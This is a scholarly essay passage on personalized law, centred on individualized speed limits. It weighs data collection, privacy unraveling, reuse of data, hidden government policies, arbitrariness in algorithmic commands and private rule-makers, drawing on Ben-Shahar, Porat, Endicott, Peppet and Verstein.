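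Endicott and Yeung's leading example is the voting age, which is meant to limit the vote to people mature enough to use it responsibly. Teenagers mature at different rates, so an algorithm might identify mature voters more accurately than a fixed age does. Endicott and Yeung still prefer a fixed age, because it expresses the community's refusal to rank its members' judgment when it gives out political power. A personal voting age would rank their judgment, however accurate it was. A fixed age also treats people alike over their lifetimes, since everyone who lives long enough gets the vote at the same age.

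Ben-Shahar and Porat largely agree. According to Endicott, they imagine a "personalized constitution" that would fit rights such as free speech to each citizen's preferences, and say that even voting rights could vary because some people value them less. But they do not propose to carry out this thought experiment. They write that where a right's main value is public and democracy depends on equal participation, personalization "might erode their foundations." The thought experiment would explain why Eidenmueller's account of the book included voting rights.

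The concession is hard to reconcile with the authors' claim that personalization serves any goal of any law better. Endicott thinks it conclusively refutes personalization as a general strategy. It does not refute personalized speed limits, whose goal is safe and quick travel. A driver's speed limit has little to do with their standing as a citizen, and Endicott and Yeung themselves accept that a computer might assess driving ability better than a human examiner.

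Much of the remaining dispute is about how far to personalize the law. Endicott supports crafting better general rules, but he thinks giving "to each their own law" would mean getting rid of law. He would be happy for drivers in a higher income band to pay 2.5 times the basic parking fine, just as he prefers an income tax to a poll tax that charges everyone the same. David's fine would differ from his friend's, but both would follow from one rule that anyone could read. Ben-Shahar's suggestion of three drinking ages could also count as a better general rule if the state published the criteria for each age.

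The distinction is less sharp than Endicott implies. On Mayson's view, all rules generalize in some way, so even an algorithm with 60 inputs applies one formula to everyone. For coordination, the number of inputs matters less than whether other people can see them or need to know the result. Drivers can anticipate a lower limit for everyone in the rain because they can all see the rain, but they can't anticipate a limit that depends on how well a stranger slept.

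## What could a government do with the data and the power to tailor rules?

A speed limit that depends on how each driver slept requires someone to record that sleep. In *Governing Through Data*, chapter 11 of their book, Ben-Shahar and Porat ask what information lawmakers would need, where they would get it, and what would happen to people's privacy. Ben-Shahar told the University of Chicago Law School that so much data in government hands might "raise a greater chill in our bones" than the same data held by Facebook, Google or Amazon.

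### Where the data would come from

Lawmakers could design personal speed limits using records from a sample of paid volunteers, but they would need a current data profile of every driver to apply them.

Ben-Shahar and Porat point out that government databases already hold much of the information. Examples include a driver's age, license history and traffic convictions. Companies hold sleep and shopping records, and the chapter asks whether they can realistically be expected to share them. In his 2019 talk, Porat cited estimates that businesses spent about $34 billion collecting data in 2013, and he thought the figure had at least doubled since. A company that has paid for data has little reason to give it away, so the government would probably have to buy it or pass a law to obtain it.

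Either method could reduce the supply of data. Verstein observes in *Privatizing Personalized Law* that people share information freely with companies in return for services, but might stop if the government used it to penalize or constrain them. For example, a driver who sleeps badly could stop wearing a watch that tracks sleep.

Company records can also reveal facts that people never chose to disclose. Porat gives the example of Target, which noticed that customers who bought certain vitamins were often pregnant. A woman who bought them might receive diaper advertisements two days later. A government with the same purchase records could make the same guess, whether or not any law required it to know.

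### Personalized privacy

The chapter treats people's interest in privacy separately from society's interest in data protection. If David doesn't mind the traffic authority knowing when he sleeps and where he drives, his consent settles the question of his own privacy. But if the authority stores every driver's trips, an official could use them to list everyone who parked near a protest. That danger would remain even if every driver had consented, because it comes from keeping so many people's records in one place.

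To protect the individual's interest in privacy, Ben-Shahar and Porat propose more personalization. Some people care about privacy more than others, so the law could protect them to different degrees and let them opt out of some privacy-sensitive personalized treatments. In 2014, Porat and Strahilevitz had similarly suggested switching on a browser's "Do Not Track" setting for consumers whose data profiles showed that they cared about privacy. The difficulty is that this requires profiling consumers to find out which of them dislike being profiled.

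An opt-out avoids this difficulty because people state their own preference, but few may use it. An American law let financial companies share customers' information unless the customers objected, and only about one in 200 did.

Porat's other safeguard, access to one's own profile, would work for binding rules too, but people would need evidence to correct errors. A driver could use a court record to remove someone else's conviction from her profile. She would find it much harder to challenge a prediction that she is impatient, because no document proves that she is patient.

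In his talk, Porat also describes a useful way to limit who sees the data. A doctor would enter a patient's ID number, and the screen would show only whether that patient should hear a little, a moderate amount or a lot about the risks of treatment, not the records behind the answer. A police officer could likewise see a driver's speed limit without seeing her medical history, though whoever ran the database would still have both.

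### What silence would reveal

An opt-out protects privacy only if people can use it without revealing what they want to hide. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, explains why this may be impossible with a standard economics example. A buyer knows that a sealed crate holds at most 100 oranges. The seller may stay silent about the number but may not lie. A seller with 100 oranges will say so to get the full price. The buyer then assumes that any silent seller has fewer than 100, so a seller with 99 also discloses the number, and so on down to the seller with one orange.

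The same thing could happen with speed limits. Suppose four drivers can safely travel at 50, 45, 40 and 35 miles per hour, and drivers who withhold their data get the average safe speed of all who withhold. If all four withheld their data, their limit would be 42.5. The two best drivers would therefore disclose their data to get 50 and 45. The average for the other two would fall to 37.5, so the driver who can safely do 40 would disclose too. The last driver would get a limit of 35, and the authority would know how well she drives without having seen any of her data.

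Verstein applies this argument to personalized law in a footnote. He suggests that people who refuse to share information might get the toughest treatment by default, so that nearly everyone would opt back in. Peppet reports a similar prediction by Global Rainmakers, a company that was installing iris scanners in Leon, Mexico, to control access to banks, medical centers and public transportation. Convicted criminals would have to enroll first. The company expected everyone else to volunteer, and one of its executives said that opting out "actually puts more of a flag on you."

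Lawmakers could stop the unraveling by fixing the speed limit for people who opt out, for example at 40. But the driver who can safely do only 35 would then opt out and drive at 40, while the two best drivers would disclose their data and go faster. Nobody would slow down, so the scheme would save travel time and probably make the road more dangerous.

A narrower opt-out would work better. If everyone's speed limit depended on age and driving record, and drivers could withhold only their sleep data, withholding it might lower their limit by two miles per hour, which many would accept. An opt-out is therefore most useful for data that make little difference to the rule, and lawmakers could often do without such data.

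### Using data for a new purpose

Birnhack (2020), in *Personalized Privacy*, replied to a revised Hebrew version of Porat and Strahilevitz's article on default rules. He criticizes them for assuming that privacy must conflict with efficiency and innovation, and must give way to them. He also thinks they concentrate on data collection and neglect what happens to the data afterwards. Finally, he says they blur the difference between businesses and public authorities, which follow different legal rules.

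His point about later use applies to one of Porat and Strahilevitz's own examples. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, had begun using credit reports to predict whether patients would take their medicine. They suggested that a doctor could rely on such a score when deciding whether to mention a rare side effect that only prolonged use can cause. They would let the patient object to the profile, but someone who lets a lender see their credit report has not agreed to hear less about a drug's risks.

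Personalized law would depend heavily on reusing data that people provided for other purposes. People buy watches to track their own sleep, and they buy vitamins for their health. A rule limiting data to the purpose for which people provided it would stop governments from using these records to set personalized speed limits and most other commands. It would also make personalized rules less precise, which would remove part of their benefit.

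Birnhack prefers to understand privacy as control, the power and legal right of people to decide what happens to data about them. Under this approach, a driver could let the traffic authority use her sleep data to set her speed limit and for nothing else. He believes privacy and efficiency can be combined, and he sees personalized defaults as a promising way to decide what should happen to the digital information people leave when they die.

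Peppet's argument is a problem for this view, because he thinks people's control over their information is "itself the undoing of their privacy." Anyone who can release their data can also come under pressure to do so. He does not conclude that privacy is doomed, since the law can restrict what people may ask for, what they may disclose and how others may use it. But a restriction that people cannot waive is paternalistic, because it stops a careful driver from benefiting from a good record. A ban on using speed-limit data in immigration, policing or employment decisions would be easier to defend. It would let careful drivers keep their higher limits and serve society's interest in data protection, which individual opt-outs do little to serve. However, a later government could repeal the ban, and it would still have the database.

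### Would the data save 12,000 lives?

Ben-Shahar answers privacy concerns by asking what is lost by protecting privacy. His figure of 12,000 lives a year comes from supposing a 30% reduction in 40,000 road deaths, and he cites no study for that reduction.

A personal speed limit prevents a death only if the driver slows down to obey it and the death would not have happened at the lower speed. Suppose, with invented figures, that slower driving would have prevented 16,000 of the 40,000 deaths, and that in 10,000 of those 16,000 cases the driver was breaking the posted limit. If those drivers ignored their personal limits too, the new limits could prevent at most 6,000 deaths, or 15%.

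To do better, the system would have to make people obey, perhaps with cars that cannot exceed the personalized limit. But such cars could also enforce the posted limit, using only data about which road they are on. The lives saved by better enforcement therefore don't justify collecting data about drivers' health and habits.

Another question is how much each kind of data adds. If limits based only on age and driving record saved 9,000 lives, and adding data on sleep and medication raised the total to 12,000, the more intrusive data would account for 3,000 of them. Saving those 3,000 people would still be a powerful reason to use the data, but lawmakers should first see whether they could save the same people another way. A car could detect signs of drowsiness, warn the driver and delete the recording, without the government learning anything about the driver's sleep.

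Insurers already offer a voluntary version. Peppet describes a Progressive program that monitored drivers' speed, braking and hours on the road, and cut premiums by up to 25% for good driving. One customer said being watched put him on his best behavior. The program leaves the speed limit uniform and keeps the data away from the traffic authority, at least at first. But Peppet uses it to illustrate how unraveling begins, because insurers may come to treat a refusal to be monitored as an admission of bad driving.

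Hellgardt (2026), in *Ethical Perspectives on Personalized Law*, doubts that personal speed limits would bring a safety gain to weigh against privacy. He argues that they would make motorway traffic less safe, because nobody could tell whether another driver was breaking the law. Even though he deliberately leaves privacy out of his analysis, he finds few ethical advantages that would justify the intrusion. Neither side has accident figures, so both are guessing about the size of the benefit, and Hellgardt is also guessing about whether it exists. A trial with volunteers on a few roads would provide better evidence, although volunteers may be more careful than other drivers.

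### Hiding a policy in millions of commands

A government could use personalized rules to "stealthily advance perverse policies", as Ben-Shahar fears. Suppose a city government wanted to discourage people in a poor district from driving downtown. If it lowered the posted speed limits on the roads out of the district, residents would notice and newspapers would ask why. If it instead set a personal speed limit for each driver, it could lower the average resident's limit by three miles per hour by giving a little weight to traits that are common in the district. Each driver would see a plausible number and have no obvious reason to complain.

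Klass argues that this way of making law would make errors and deliberate wrongdoing in the legislative process harder to detect. He adds that people would receive individual commands with no explanation of why they are treated differently from one another, which he regards as a threat to the rule of law.

Commodity exchanges limit how much of a product one trader may hold, so that nobody can control the market. Verstein describes how a large soybean trader obtained a hidden exemption from these limits in 1989 and caught other traders unaware when it cornered the market. Under a uniform rule, a favor like this has to take the form of an exemption. Verstein notes that a corrupt favor could be harder to spot in a complex personalized law because it would look like one more adjustment among many.

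A government could also tailor the kind of pressure it puts on people. In Hellgardt's example, a state that wants more young people to accept jobs threatens one person with a fine and offers another extra paid vacation, depending on their personalities. He sees an advantage in leaving law-abiding people alone and concentrating on likely offenders, but he warns that this would severely restrict the freedom of people identified as potential lawbreakers. They would be restricted because of a prediction, before they had broken any law.

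Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that algorithms could make lawmaking more open, because an algorithm needs specific goals and priorities and legislators would have to state what they had agreed on. Today, a party that cares about safety and one that cares about travel time can both vote for "reasonable" speed limits and leave the conflict unresolved. To program personalized limits, they would have to decide how many hours of delay they would accept to prevent one death, and voters could see the answer.

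Verstein argues that if a law combines 20 factors and assigns a weight to each, people can check whether the weights are appropriate and object at once if race is one of the factors. He says a human official who quietly takes race into account is harder to catch. But he also warns that the law might exist only as an algorithm tied to a set of data, and that even the legislators who passed it might not understand it.

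Publishing the city's goals would do little to expose its scheme. The stated aim could be to reduce accidents while adding as little travel time as possible, and the bias could enter later, when analysts chose the data. To find it, outsiders would need the list of traits, their weights and the average limits in each district. But publishing these details would also help people game the rule, so the government would always have a respectable excuse to keep them secret.

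Ben-Shahar now treats the first step, stating a rule's goals and their relative weights in advance, as an open question. *The Plausibility of Algorithmic Legal Commands* (Ben-Shahar, 2026) examines whether lawmakers can do this and whether they should.

### A tax bill without a reason

Endicott thinks that a government could treat people arbitrarily even if its officials were honest. He imagines replacing the income tax with an algorithm that uses people's spending and other financial behavior to estimate how much each of them can afford to pay. The only basis for each tax demand would be "the unregulated say-so of the machine." The algorithm might still measure ability to pay better than income does, and it would remove the opportunities for corruption that arise when human tax collectors decide case by case.

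Endicott and Yeung consider government arbitrary when it doesn't respond to the reasons it ought to act on. They concede that general rules are somewhat arbitrary too, because their lines could have been drawn elsewhere. A person who earns a dollar more than the limit for a benefit has a fair complaint, but the official who turns them down can point to the rule, and the legislature can defend having a limit. With a purely algorithmic tax, the state would take responsibility for making people pay but much less for the amount.

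The state could publish the formula, but this would only partly answer the objection. Suppose David learned that buying concert tickets had added $400 to his tax bill because people who buy them can usually afford to pay more. He would know how the state had calculated the amount. But even if the correlation improved the state's predictions, it would not explain why he should pay more than a neighbor with the same income who spends as much on restaurants.

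The objection applies fully to a speed limit based on furniture pads, but it has less force against one based on eyesight, since anyone can see why a driver with poor vision should go more slowly. Lawmakers could allow only traits whose relevance they were willing to defend in public, and accept some loss of accuracy. That would answer much of Endicott's complaint and reduce the data the government had to collect.

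Haim Levy extends the rule-of-law objection by comparing law with medicine. Personalized medicine operates within professional regulation and scientific evidence, and doctors have a duty of loyalty to their patients, but law has no equivalent. This matters for privacy because a patient tells a doctor about her insomnia to get treatment, while a traffic authority would use the same fact to restrict her for the sake of other people. Levy would allow personalized law only in narrow areas and with strict safeguards.

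He also doubts that it would stay useful, because automation may reduce the differences in human behavior that personalized rules depend on. Once a car drives itself, for example, its passenger's reflexes and sleep no longer affect the risk, and the government loses its main justification for keeping a record of them.

### Would private rule-makers be safer?

If the main danger is government power, private organizations could make the rules instead. Verstein argues that they are often better placed than the state to personalize law. Google already knows where many people drive, and it could send each driver a speed limit over the same connection that supplies the data. He cites survey evidence that Americans often trust private companies more than the federal government to protect their information. People might also share more data if it stayed with the company.

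Commodity exchanges show that private personalized rules can work. At the time of Verstein's article, a trader whose holdings of Treasury bond futures on the Chicago Board of Trade reached $1 billion had to stop buying while the exchange asked about their strategy. The exchange could then order a reduction or allow more purchases, up to a $3 billion ceiling for everyone. Traders are professionals who agree to the exchange's rules and can, to some extent, take their business elsewhere, but some still resented individual orders. One trader who ignored an order to reduce his holdings complained that nobody had told him to get out when he was losing half a million dollars.

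Roads are much less suited to private rule-making, as Verstein recognizes. Someone with only one road to their house can't meaningfully refuse its rules, and few people would let a company imprison drivers for speeding. His privacy argument also rests partly on the fact that people readily sign away their rights, which gives companies a reason to prefer private rule-making but hardly protects their customers.

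Verstein acknowledges that a private rule-maker has little reason to consider people it has no contract with. Google would have an incentive to please drivers, who could switch to a rival that offered higher speed limits. The pedestrians those drivers might hit would have no comparable influence over Google, whereas they can vote for the government that sets speed limits now.
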